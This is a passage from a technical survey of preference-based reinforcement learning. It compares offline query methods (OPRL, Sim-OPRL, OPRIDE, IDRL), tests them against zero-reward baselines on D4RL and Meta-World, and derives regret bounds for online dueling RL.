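The evidence that active questions improve the reward model is more consistent. After ten rounds, the ensemble trained on disagreement questions predicted new answers better than the one trained on random questions in all six environments tested. Its accuracy was 78% compared with 69% on Maze2D-Medium, and 88% compared with 84% on Flow-Merge, but on Flow-Merge it led to a worse policy. Zhou and Biyik likewise found that better predictions of answers did not produce better policies.

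### Behaviour that no recording shows

Using OPRL, a robot learned to circle an open maze from recordings of trips between random points. One of the researchers answered questions about short segments, preferring counter-clockwise movement, and the resulting policy circled indefinitely. No single recording contained an orbit, but together the recordings covered all its parts, and the policy joined them up. OPRL also taught a robot to trace a "Z" in the same maze. In a different maze, the robot learned to take a longer route around a forbidden area after 25 actively chosen questions.

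These recordings cover the steps of a good policy but not its whole trajectories. In the two-doorway example from the section on pessimism, comparisons of whole trajectories could not show which turns were good. Short segments reduce this problem because each answer concerns only a few steps.

The researchers judged the orbits by eye but measured a similar result on CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track to control a hinged pole. The data were 1,000 recordings of random actions, each 200 steps long. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 steps per recording, compared with 111 under the learned policy. When the rater instead preferred counter-clockwise spinning, the average time the pole spent spinning that way rose from 72 steps to 190.

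Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot study with six people. All six taught the robot to orbit and to reach a goal in the medium maze. For the goal task, each person first labelled 100 random pairs, because retraining the ensemble between questions would have taken too long. The query rules then selected 15 of those answers.

| Source of the answers | Random selection | Ensemble disagreement | True reward |
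|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the six people | 119.8 | 117.3 | 134.6 |
| All 600 answers pooled | 122.5 | 122.6 | 134.6 |

These are raw scores, and a policy trained with zero reward at every step gets 34.5. Fifteen human answers were therefore enough to teach most of the task, but actively choosing which pairs to compare made no clear difference. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the small pools, since the full dataset offers far more pairs to choose from. However, when Zhou and Biyik tested five methods on crowd-sourced answers, active selection did not beat random selection for any of them.

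### Good policies from meaningless rewards

Before comparing query rules, Shin and colleagues checked whether learning from their test datasets required a good reward. The datasets came from D4RL, a widely used collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. In each one, they replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward, so that the rewards gave no information about which action was better, and then trained a policy as usual.

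On many datasets this hardly mattered. On Hopper-medium, which contains recordings of a moderately skilled one-legged robot, the policy scored 1,152 when trained with the true reward, 1,193 with the constant reward and 964 with the zero reward. A policy that acted at random scored 18. On HalfCheetah-medium, the scores were 4,096 with the true reward, 3,984 with the constant reward and 3,898 with the zero reward.

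The researchers then measured how much of the possible score depends on the reward. They took the gap between the true-reward score and the best score obtained without reward information, and divided it by the gap between the true-reward score and the worst score obtained without it. The scores without reward information included that of a random policy. On Maze2D-Medium, the true reward gave a score of 134.6, the random policy 44.8 and the constant reward 30.5, so the measure is (134.6 − 44.8)/(134.6 − 30.5), or 86%. On HalfCheetah-medium it is 2.5%.

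Only five of the 17 datasets reached the researchers' 20% threshold, and these are the five compared under the query rules above. HalfCheetah-random was exactly at 20%. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, used a threshold of 25%.

Whether a dataset passes can also depend on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah-medium-replay, which was recorded during an agent's training, AWR scored 4,138 with the true reward and 3,935 with the constant reward. CQL scored 5,603 with the true reward and 1,145 with the constant reward.

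### Why the reward can be irrelevant

For AWR, part of the explanation follows from the formula. If every reward is zero, then *G* and *V*(*s*) are both zero and every recorded action gets a weight of $e^0=1$. The algorithm then just copies the recorded behaviour (*behavioural cloning*), which works well if experts made the recordings.

A constant reward can add information when recordings differ in length. A Hopper recording ends when the robot falls, so with a positive constant at every step, the robot collects more reward the longer it stays upright. AWR then gives more weight to actions that kept it from falling. This is probably why the constant helped on Hopper-random, where the scores were 123 with the true reward, 130 with the constant and 29 with a reward of zero.

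But copying cannot explain every case. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. They tested zero rewards, random rewards and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several datasets, policies trained on these wrong rewards did better than both behavioural cloning and the recorded behaviour, and in a few cases better than policies trained on the true reward.

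Their explanation starts from pessimism, which makes an offline algorithm avoid actions that might lead outside its data. Over many steps, this gives the agent a reason to stay in familiar situations, which Li and colleagues call a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner, given a possibly wrong reward $\tilde r$, approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\ \text{never leaving the recorded states and actions}.$$

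The learner's behaviour therefore depends on which policies satisfy the constraint. If all of them are nearly optimal for the true reward, it doesn't matter which one scores highest under $\tilde r$. Li and colleagues call data with this property *positively biased*. Expert recordings have this property, and recordings of poor behaviour can have it too.

A grid containing a key and some lava illustrates this. Recordings in which the agent touched lava stopped early, and the others ran until a time limit. The key was the only place where an agent could stay indefinitely without running past the end of the data. A pessimistic learner went to the key under all three wrong rewards, including one that penalised reaching it. Behavioural cloning failed because it copied the typical recorded action in each square, regardless of where that action led.

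The experiments mostly fit this account. In most of the Hopper and Walker datasets, the robot earned more in longer recordings, and the two algorithms with provable pessimism generally did well with wrong rewards. All HalfCheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate how much the robot earned, and wrong rewards mostly led to policies no better than copying on these datasets. The true reward also mattered more in datasets that mix the behaviour of many policies, because an agent can stay within such data in many ways, some of them bad.

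Diverse data allowed OPRL to teach a robot to orbit, but they also make the policy depend on the learned reward being right. Biased data can also keep the designer from getting good behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that if no good behaviour stays within the data, even the correct reward will not produce it.

### Reading a score against a zero-reward baseline

A high policy score is evidence of a good learned reward only if an uninformative reward leads to a much lower score. The table shows Shin and colleagues' results for both kinds of reward on the same scale, with 0 for acting at random and 100 for the true reward.

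| Dataset | Constant reward | Zero reward | Learned, random pairs | Learned, ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 13 | 10 | 78 | 94 |
| Maze2D-Medium | −16 | −11 | 72 | 86 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 80 | 80 | 96 | 114 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 97 | 95 | 102 | 103 |
| Hopper-medium | 104 | 83 | 90 | 94 |

The learned reward clearly helped in the two mazes. On Hopper-medium, it led to a score of 94, but the constant reward, which needs no answers from raters, led to a higher one. HalfCheetah-random passed the researchers' test, yet an uninformative reward already reaches 80 there, so even this dataset leaves little room to distinguish good rewards from bad ones.

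This weakens many published comparisons, since most papers on offline preference learning tested their methods on D4RL, according to *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024). Researchers still commonly fit a reward, use it to label the recordings and run an offline algorithm, as *PrefMoE* (2026) does. A policy trained on zero rewards is an easy control for such experiments, and Zhou and Biyik included one for each of their 12 tasks. Researchers can also measure the correlation between learned and true rewards, as *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) does, but this requires a known reward that matches what the raters were asked to judge.

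### Datasets where the reward matters

Choi and colleagues built new datasets to address the problem, using robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and walking and hopping tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. For most of their tests, they recorded agents during training until the agents succeeded about half the time. They then trained policies with zero, random and sign-reversed rewards to confirm that these policies fail. On a box-closing task, policies succeeded 93.4% of the time with the true reward and 0.5% with zero reward. The smallest gap among the robot-arm tasks was on a sweeping task, where the rates were 78.8% and 24.7%.

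A benchmark's suitability depends on its recorded data as well as its environment. Li and colleagues also used Meta-World, but their recordings came from a scripted expert and noisy copies of it, with a signal that marked success as a permanent end state. On several of those tasks, policies trained on wrong rewards did at least as well as behavioural cloning.

The new datasets are also a harder test of OPRL. Averaged over eight robot-arm tasks, the success rate was 86% with the true reward. With 500 simulated answers, OPRL reached 42.5%, compared with 40.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on random pairs. With 1,000 answers, OPRL reached 43.0% and the ordinary model 43.8%, so choosing questions by disagreement made almost no difference.

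Choi and colleagues used the same number of answers to sort segments into ranked lists, which imply many further comparisons. With the logistic model, this raised the average at 500 answers only to 45.9%. The average reached 74.8% when they also made a segment's strength in the choice model proportional to its return instead of to the exponential of its return. Adding OPRL's query rule to the ranked lists helped on two tasks and hurt on a third. Choi and colleagues suspect that choosing queries by disagreement can select too many similar segments that are hard to tell apart.

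## Choosing comparisons that identify the best policy: Sim-OPRL and OPRIDE

In Shin and colleagues' experiments, choosing questions by disagreement produced more accurate reward models but not reliably better policies. One explanation is that a reward model can improve in ways that don't affect what the agent should do. Policy-directed querying avoids this by choosing questions whose answers help identify the best policy.

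### Questions that cannot change the plan

Suppose the small robot's rewards for moving and docking are known, but the rewards for two squares are uncertain. The puddle's penalty is either 3 or 9, and a rug in the bottom-right corner is worth either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. Route A avoids both squares and returns 6. The mirror image of Route A crosses the rug and returns 7 or 5. Route C goes through the puddle and returns 3 or −3. Route E follows Route A but bumps into the wall six times and returns 0.

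| Question (with β = 1) | Chance that the rater picks the first route | Information gain (bits) | Expected improvement in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| C or E? | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Mirror image or A? | 0.73 or 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Disagreement and information gain are both higher for the first question, since its answer reveals a lot about the puddle. But the best route avoids the puddle whether the penalty is 3 or 9. The second question yields less information but can change the plan. If the rater prefers the mirror image, the chance that the rug is good rises to 73%, and the robot can expect 6.46 from crossing it instead of 6. That happens half the time, so asking the question adds 0.23 to the robot's expected return.

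Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this kind of waste in online learning. When they used PEBBLE to teach an agent to cross a square area to a goal, the segments selected by disagreement typically lay outside the region the current policy visited. The agent learned much faster when they restricted the questions to recent behaviour. On several walking tasks, taking even 20% of the questions from the agent's whole history worsened the results.

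A learner with only recordings has no recent behaviour to ask about. It has to work out for itself which behaviour matters.

### Information-directed reward learning

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, gave a general method for this, known as IDRL. The learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions. It samples several of them and finds the best policy for each, which gives it a set of policies that could still be optimal. Let $G(\pi)$ be the return of policy π, which is uncertain because the reward is. IDRL then makes two choices:

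$$\pi_1,\pi_2=\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'}H\big(G(\pi)-G(\pi')\big),\qquad q=\arg\max_{q}I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\,\text{answer to }q\big).$$

The learner first picks the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain, as measured by the entropy *H*. It then picks the question whose answer is expected to reduce that uncertainty most, as measured by the information gain *I*. If the learner's beliefs are Gaussian, it picks the two candidates whose difference has the largest variance, then the question that leaves the least variance in that difference.

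In the rug example, no plausible reward makes C or E the best route, so the candidates are A and its mirror image. The question doesn't have to show either policy in full. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has four moves to collect food and can ask a person to rate each item. Both plausible policies collect a cherry and no pear, so the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn.

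The clearest results come from a task in which a simulated robot moves along a corridor and stops at a goal. A simulated expert gave short clips numerical ratings instead of comparing them. After 20 ratings, a swimming robot trained with IDRL fell short of the best return by 2.4, compared with 11.8 for random questions and 13.3 for questions chosen to reveal the most about the reward. For a four-legged robot, the shortfalls were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. IDRL found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall.

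It also needed about 40 hours of computing per run, while the other methods needed two or three. Updating the candidate policies took most of that time. Computing them only once cut the time to 10 to 20 hours, but raised the shortfalls to 7.6 and 12.

Lindner and colleagues also built a version with a neural reward model and tested it on eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons. It learned faster on average but did worse than choosing questions at random in a few tasks, including HalfCheetah. They warn that a reward model learned this way may transfer poorly to new environments. For instance, if a wall blocked the small robot's two edge routes, the puddle's penalty would matter, but the learner would have no comparisons about it.

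### Sim-OPRL: asking about simulated behaviour

IDRL assumes that trying out policies is cheap. Pace and colleagues wanted a method for settings such as intensive care, where a learner has recordings and can consult experts but can't experiment. Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, tries out policies in a learned model of the environment:

1. It fits five models of the dynamics to the recordings, each on its own random resample. The dynamics are uncertain where these models disagree.
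2. It fits five reward models to the answers collected so far.
3. For each reward model, it finds the policy that earns the most in the learned dynamics, after subtracting a penalty for actions with uncertain consequences. These policies are the candidates.
4. It simulates ten trajectories from each candidate and selects the two, from different candidates, whose comparison is most uncertain.
5. It shows this pair to a rater, adds the answer to the data and returns to step 2.

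If $P_i$ is the probability that reward model *i* predicts, the uncertainty in step 4 is

$$u_P(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\max_{i,j}\big|P_i(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)-P_j(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)\big|.$$

For the robot's mirror image and A, this is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. For C and E, it is 0.91, but step 3 has already excluded both.

When the question budget runs out, Sim-OPRL chooses the policy that maximises $\hat R-\lambda_R u_R-\lambda_T u_T$ in the learned dynamics. Here $u_R$ and $u_T$ measure disagreement among the reward models and among the dynamics models, and $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_T$ set how heavily each is penalised. Sim-OPRL is therefore pessimistic about both reward and dynamics when it chooses the final policy, but only about dynamics when it chooses questions. It makes sense to ask questions where the reward is uncertain, because a rater's answer can resolve that uncertainty, but no answer can reveal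 what an unrecorded action would do to a patient.

Pace and colleagues point out that hospitals may prefer to show experts synthetic patients instead of confidential records. However, every answer in their experiments came from the environment's true reward function. They did not test whether a doctor can sensibly compare two simulated courses of treatment, which may contain events that no real patient would go through.

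### The coverage term that disappears

Pace and colleagues prove a bound on the final policy's loss for each way of choosing questions, assuming in both cases that the learner finishes with the same pessimistic policy search. With $N_o$ recorded steps and $N_p$ questions, and with $L_T$ and $L_R$ for factors that grow only logarithmically with the data, the bounds are

$$\text{recorded pairs (OPRL):}\quad H R_{\max}C_T\sqrt{\frac{L_T}{N_o}}\;+\;2\alpha\kappa\,C_R\sqrt{\frac{L_R}{N_p}},$$

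$$\text{simulated pairs (Sim-OPRL):}\quad H R_{\max}C_T\sqrt{\frac{L_T}{N_o}}\;+\;2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{L_R}{N_p}}.$$

The first term, which is the same in both bounds, measures the loss from an imperfect dynamics model. Its coefficient $C_T$ is large when the recordings cover the best policy poorly. The second term measures the loss from an imperfect reward model. In OPRL's bound, this term contains another coverage coefficient, $C_R$. It is the average uncertainty of comparisons that involve the best policy, divided by the average uncertainty of comparisons between recorded trajectories. The factor α is 1 for random questions and at most 1 for questions chosen by uncertainty.

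If comparisons with the best policy are five times as uncertain as recorded ones, $C_R$ is 5. OPRL with random questions then needs 25 times as many answers as Sim-OPRL to make its second term equally small. $C_R$ can be very large because recordings rarely contain whole trajectories like those of the best policy, even when they contain all the steps.

Sim-OPRL avoids this factor by asking about the pair of candidate policies whose comparison is most uncertain. If the true reward is among the plausible ones, the candidates include the best policy that the learner could find with the available dynamics. A comparison between that policy and any other candidate is then at most as uncertain as the chosen one, so answers that reduce the uncertainty about the chosen pairs also reduce the uncertainty about the best policy.

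These are upper bounds on the loss, so they do not prove that simulated pairs are better on every problem. The bounds still depend on κ, and they show no advantage for uncertainty sampling over random questions when α is 1.

Asking more questions cannot remove the dynamics term. If imperfect dynamics account for a loss of $\epsilon_T$, the learner needs a number of questions proportional to $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$ to guarantee a total loss below $\epsilon$. For a target loss of 20 points, it needs four times as many questions as with perfect dynamics if imperfect dynamics account for 10 points, and 16 times as many if they account for 15.

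### How many questions simulation saved

Pace and colleagues counted how many questions each method needed to get within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is for an online method that runs its candidate policies in the real environment and learns the dynamics as it goes. Each number is an average over six runs.

| Task | Recorded pairs, random | Recorded pairs, most uncertain | Sim-OPRL | Real interaction |
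|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulation | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL reduces the number of questions most on the Star MDP, but the recordings there particularly favour simulation. The problem has only five states and three-step episodes, and one state with a negative reward appears in every recorded trajectory. When a rater compares two recordings, that state's reward mostly cancels, as the docking reward does for the small robot. A simulated trajectory can avoid the state, so a single question can reveal that it is bad. On the gridworld, the four rooms and HalfCheetah, Sim-OPRL needed between 23% and 30% fewer questions than uncertainty sampling.

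The sepsis task is more demanding, with 1,440 patient states and three treatments that the learner can turn on or off. The reward is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. The recordings contain 10,000 episodes from a nearly optimal policy with some random actions. Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many questions as uncertainty sampling, but three times as many as the online method. The gap between Sim-OPRL and the online method indicates how much the quality of the dynamics model matters.

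On HalfCheetah, with a fixed budget of 30 questions, Sim-OPRL had a smaller advantage over uncertainty sampling. With recordings of random behaviour, Sim-OPRL scored 49 and uncertainty sampling 47, each with a margin of error of about 10, while random questions scored 17. With a mixture of medium and expert recordings, the scores were 80, 72 and 57. Uncertainty sampling did much better than random questions here, although Choi and colleagues found almost no difference on their robot-arm tasks. It might have done better still if the researchers had let it choose each question from more than 45 pairs.

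### What the method depends on

Pace and colleagues tested what each part of Sim-OPRL contributes, but only on one small problem, the Star MDP. Performance fell when the final policy ignored uncertainty, because it then relied on a state that the recordings did not show how to reach. It also fell when the simulated policies ignored uncertain dynamics, because some questions were then about behaviour whose value the learner could not estimate anyway. Learning was also slower when the method compared any two candidates instead of the most uncertain pair.

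More recordings made the dynamics model more accurate and reduced the number of questions needed, for both Sim-OPRL and uncertainty sampling. Recordings of better behaviour usually helped too, except when they came from a perfectly optimal policy. Every trajectory in that dataset was the same, so the learner could not work out what other actions do or why they are worse. Recordings from policies of intermediate quality were the most varied and gave the most accurate dynamics and reward models overall. The most accurate models did not always lead to the best policy, because the models only need to be accurate for the trajectories of good policies.

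### OPRIDE: disagreement about value

A learner can also direct its questions towards good policies without simulating anything. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, a different group from the one behind FB-PbRL, choose pairs of recorded segments, as OPRL does, but score them with value functions. For each of several reward models, OPRIDE runs an offline algorithm called implicit Q-learning (IQL) to estimate the future return from each state. It then asks about the pair of segments that maximises

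$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|,$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are the value functions for two different reward models.

The subtraction removes disagreement between models that a comparison cannot resolve. Suppose model *i* assigns two segments values of 8 and 9, and model *j* assigns them 2 and 3. The models differ by 6 on each segment, but both value the second segment 1 higher than the first, so the score is 0. If the values are instead 8 and 3 under model *i* and 2 and 7 under model *j*, the first segment is 5 higher than the second under model *i* but 5 lower under model *j*, so the score is 10.

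Using values instead of rewards excludes questions like the one about the puddle. The small robot's best route from every square avoids the puddle, so the optimal value of each square is the same whether the penalty is 3 or 9. The value functions differ at the square to the left of the rug, which is worth 8 if the rug is good and 6 if it is bad. The square above the start is worth 7 in both cases, so comparing the two squares gives a score of 2.

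This works perfectly only if the value functions describe optimal behaviour. With OPRIDE's setting, IQL's estimates lie between the value of the average recorded action and that of the best one. If most recordings go through the puddle, its penalty still affects the values, and OPRIDE may still choose questions about it.

The method takes little compute because its reward models share all layers except the last. Yang and colleagues used only two reward models in their main experiments, and training took about an hour on one graphics card.

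### Discounting uncertain futures

After the last question, OPRIDE labels all the recordings with the average of its reward models and trains a policy with IQL. At this stage an overestimated reward can mislead the policy, because an error at one step also raises the value of every step that leads to it. OPRIDE limits the damage by lowering the discount factor where the value estimates disagree:

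$$\hat\gamma(s,a)=\begin{cases}\gamma_{\text{small}} & \text{if the variance of }Q_1(s,a),\dots,Q_M(s,a)\text{ is among the top }m\%\text{ in the batch,}\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each $Q_i(s,a)$ is the estimated value of an action under one of the *M* reward models. The main experiments use γ = 0.99, $\gamma_{\text{small}}$ = 0.7 and *m* = 30. A predicted future value of 10 normally adds 9.9 to an action's value, but it adds only 7 if the models' estimates for that action differ widely.

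Using a smaller discount factor for uncertain actions is pessimistic only when future values are positive. If the predicted future value is −10, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 changes its contribution from −9.9 to −7, which makes the uncertain action look better. Comparisons do not determine the additive constant in a learned reward, so whether the rule is pessimistic can depend on how the designer sets that constant.

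On a bin-picking task, the method scored 93.3 with $\gamma_{\text{small}}$ at 0.7, 72.1 at 0.5 and 70.9 at 0.95, although Yang and colleagues describe it as robust to this choice. Measuring these scores requires running the policies, so a designer with only recordings would struggle to find the best setting. The researchers also report that lowering the discount factor works much better than penalising uncertain rewards directly, but their scores for the reward penalty are identical to those they list elsewhere for an earlier method with random questions. The comparison therefore seems to change the query rule as well as the penalty.

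### A bound with two terms, or three

Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised version of OPRIDE. With *N* for the size of the dataset and *K* for the number of questions, the expected loss is at most of the order

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger\log(N|\mathcal Q||\Pi|)}{N(1-\gamma)^2}}}_{\text{limited recordings}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,d\,\log(K|\Delta\mathcal R|)}{K(1-\gamma)}}}_{\text{limited answers}}.$$

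The coefficient $C^\dagger$ measures how well the recordings cover the best policy. The symbols $|\mathcal Q|$, $|\Pi|$ and $|\Delta\mathcal R|$ are the numbers of value functions, policies and return differences that the learner considers. The *Eluder dimension* *d* is roughly the length of the longest series of comparisons in which no answer is determined by the earlier ones. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is effectively the number of steps that the agent looks ahead, which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

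Up to logarithmic factors, quadrupling the number of questions halves the second term and leaves the first unchanged. As in Pace and colleagues' bounds, asking more questions cannot make up for poor recordings.

This two-term bound applies when the learner can run its two chosen policies and ask about the resulting trajectories. OPRIDE itself asks only about recorded segments, and for that case Yang and colleagues prove a bound with a third term,

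$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(N|\Delta\mathcal R|)}{N(1-\gamma)}},$$

where *C* is the coverage ratio for states. Restricting questions to recordings therefore brings back a coverage cost, as it does for OPRL. In Pace and colleagues' analysis of OPRL, more answers reduce that cost, but here only more recordings do.

The theorems do not cover the variable discount factor. The idealised algorithm uses a different kind of pessimism and outputs an average of all the policies it selected for questions.

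### Ten questions on Meta-World

The main experiments allowed only ten questions per task and used simulated answers about 50-step segments. On ten Meta-World tasks, Yang and colleagues report average scores of 65.3 for OPRIDE, 57.0 for IDRL and 30.4 for OPRL, although OPRIDE's ten individual scores average 67.3. Across all 24 Meta-World tasks in the paper, the averages are 61.3 for OPRIDE, 52.5 for IDRL and 32.9 for OPRL, and OPRIDE beats IDRL on 21 tasks. On six tasks in which a four-legged robot moves through a maze, OPRIDE's lead over IDRL is smaller, 56.8 to 52.8.

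OPRL was designed for far more than ten questions, since Shin and colleagues considered even 25 initial answers too few on HalfCheetah. The methods also differ in more than how they choose questions. Contrastive preference learning, which has no rule for choosing them, averaged 56.6 on the same ten tasks, almost the same as IDRL.

A test on seven tasks isolates the query rule by keeping the variable discount factor throughout:

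| Task | Random questions | Disagreement about reward | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Button press (wall) | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Door closing | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Faucet closing | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Peg insertion | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reaching | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

On average, choosing questions by disagreement about reward did no better than choosing them at random, and it did worse on four of the seven tasks. Choosing them by disagreement about value did better than random on all seven, although peg insertion and sweeping account for about two-thirds of its total lead. The discount rule also helped. Random questions with the rule averaged 58.1 on these tasks, compared with 45.8 for a Preference Transformer without it.

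In a separate experiment, 15 people with gaming experience each answered 50 questions about each of five Atari games. OPRIDE scored higher than IDRL on all five, for example 257 against 154 on Breakout. This shows that OPRIDE can work with human raters and images. It doesn't show that ten human answers are enough, because the experiment used 750 per game.

### When no reward does almost as well

Yang and colleagues also trained policies on seven Meta-World tasks with a reward of zero at every step. Four of these tasks are among the ten in the main comparison, so the scores on those four can be compared.

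| Task | Zero reward | OPRL | IDRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 30.7 | 59.1 |
| Push (wall) | 81.9 | 7.4 | 89.2 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 34.3 | 44.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 73.0 | 78.5 |

On the push task, OPRIDE scores 1.6 points higher than a policy trained with a reward of zero, which carries no information about the task. This lead is well within the reported margin of 5.4, so the high score is not evidence that the agent learned what to do from ten answers. OPRIDE's large lead over OPRL and IDRL on this task mostly reflects their poor learned rewards, which produced much worse policies than the zero reward did. On sweeping, OPRIDE beats the zero reward by almost 50 points, which is good evidence that its learned reward is useful. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of test for all offline algorithms.

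IQL's score of 57.5 on push with a reward of zero is hard to explain. Only 5% of the recordings came from a scripted policy with some added noise, and in the rest the robot acted at random 80% of the time. With zero reward, IQL should amount to behavioural cloning, as AWR does, but Yang and colleagues report a score of 1.2 for cloning on the same task.

Their test of different question budgets gives yet another figure for OPRIDE on push after ten questions, 50.9, which is below the zero-reward score. The score rose to 76.8 with 20 questions and 84.0 with 100. A good reward therefore does help on this task, but ten answers were too few to show it.

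## Online querying with guarantees: confidence sets and randomised exploration

OPRL, Sim-OPRL and OPRIDE start from recorded trajectories. A learner without them has to produce every trajectory it asks about, so it loses return while it learns what people want. Christiano and colleagues showed that learning without recordings can work in practice. Theorists prove bounds on how fast cumulative regret can grow with the number of episodes *T*. If it grows like √*T*, the average regret per episode shrinks like 1/√*T*, so a hundred times as many episodes make it ten times smaller.

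### Two policies and one answer per episode

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, proved one of the first regret bounds for comparisons of whole trajectories. In each episode, their learner runs two policies and shows a rater one trajectory from each. The rater gives one answer, which follows the logistic model. The episode's regret is the average of the two policies' losses, so a bad policy increases regret even if the learner runs it only for comparison.

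They assume that a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of *d* known features, $R(\tau)=w^\top\phi(\tau)$, with unknown weights *w*. The features can describe the trajectory as a whole, such as whether the robot ever got wet. The best policy may then depend on the past, because a robot that is already wet loses nothing by entering a puddle.

Let $\phi(\pi)$ be the average features of the trajectories that policy π produces. When the learner knows the environment's dynamics, the algorithm, LPbRL, repeats four steps:

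1. It fits weights $\hat w$ to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. It updates the *design matrix* $V=\lambda I+\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, where $x_i$ is the difference between the average features of the two policies in episode *i*. The constant λ keeps *V* invertible. The uncertainty about a feature difference *x* is $\|x\|_{V^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$, which is small if earlier pairs differed in the same way.
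3. It keeps each policy π that may still be optimal, meaning that for every rival π′,
$$\hat w^\top(\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi'))+\gamma\,\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\|_{V^{-1}}\ge 0.$$
4. It runs the two remaining policies whose feature difference is most uncertain.

The number γ sets how much uncertainty about a policy counts in its favour. It comes from a confidence ellipsoid like the one for fixed data.

### An example with two features

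Suppose the features count how often the small robot enters the puddle and how often it crosses a rug. Let λ = 1, and suppose the two policies in each of nine earlier pairs differed only by one puddle entry. The design matrix then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty is 1/√10 = 0.32 along the puddle feature and 1 along the rug feature.

| Policies compared | Feature difference | Uncertainty |
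|---|---|---|
| Puddle against neither | (1, 0) | 0.32 |
| Rug against neither | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Puddle and rug against neither | (1, 1) | 1.05 |

The last pair is the most uncertain, but the learner should not run it if the data already show that the puddle is bad. Suppose the fitted weights are −1.6 for the puddle and 0 for the rug, and γ = 2. Entering the puddle then changes the return by at most −1.6 + 2 × 0.32 ≈ −0.97, so step 3 removes both policies that enter it. The learner instead compares crossing the rug with avoiding it, which reduces the uncertainty along the rug feature to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

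### Why the regret grows like √T

If the confidence ellipsoid contains the true weights, the best policy survives step 3. The loss of any other surviving policy is at most 2γ times the uncertainty of its comparison with the best one. Since the learner runs the most uncertain pair of survivors, the loss of each policy in that pair is at most 2γ times the pair's uncertainty.

The total regret is therefore at most 2γ times the sum of these uncertainties, and each comparison reduces the uncertainty of later ones. With a single feature and differences of size 1, the uncertainties are 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on. They add up to 18.6 over 100 episodes and 198.5 over 10,000. With *d* features, the sum grows like √(*dT*). Since γ grows like κ√*d*, the regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order

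$$\kappa\,d\,\sqrt T.$$

This bound doesn't depend on the number of states. In a simpler problem with one-step decisions and numerical rewards, every learner's worst-case regret is at least of the order *d*√*T*, so the bound's dependence on *d* and *T* is nearly optimal. Pacchiano and colleagues also state a version with √κ in place of κ that holds when the regularisation is strong enough.

If the dynamics are unknown, the learner estimates them from its own trajectories. It rates policies more optimistically when they take actions it has rarely tried. For *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps per episode, estimating the dynamics adds terms of the order $H^2\sqrt{SAdT}$ and $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT}$ to the regret bound.

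The constants in the proof are too conservative for practical use. Suppose there are two features, the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, and the permitted chance of failure δ is 0.05. Then γ is above 100 even for 100 episodes. A difference of 1 in a feature can change the return by at most 1, so LPbRL would need more than 10,000 comparisons along that feature before it could rule out any policy.

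### Why the search is too expensive

The small robot must choose among four directions in each of eight squares. Even if its choice depends only on the square, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 policies and more than two billion pairs of policies. A ten-by-ten grid has about 4 × 10⁵⁹ policies.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle this many policies because a return is a sum of rewards. A planner can work backwards from the dock and find the best direction in each square without listing whole policies. The uncertainty about a pair of policies isn't a sum over steps. Crossing the rug adds to it only if the other policy avoids the rug, and the two features can interact in *V*. How much a step adds to the uncertainty therefore depends on everything else the two policies do.

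Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the same obstacle affects optimistic algorithms. These choose the policy with the highest plausible advantage over a comparison policy π′,

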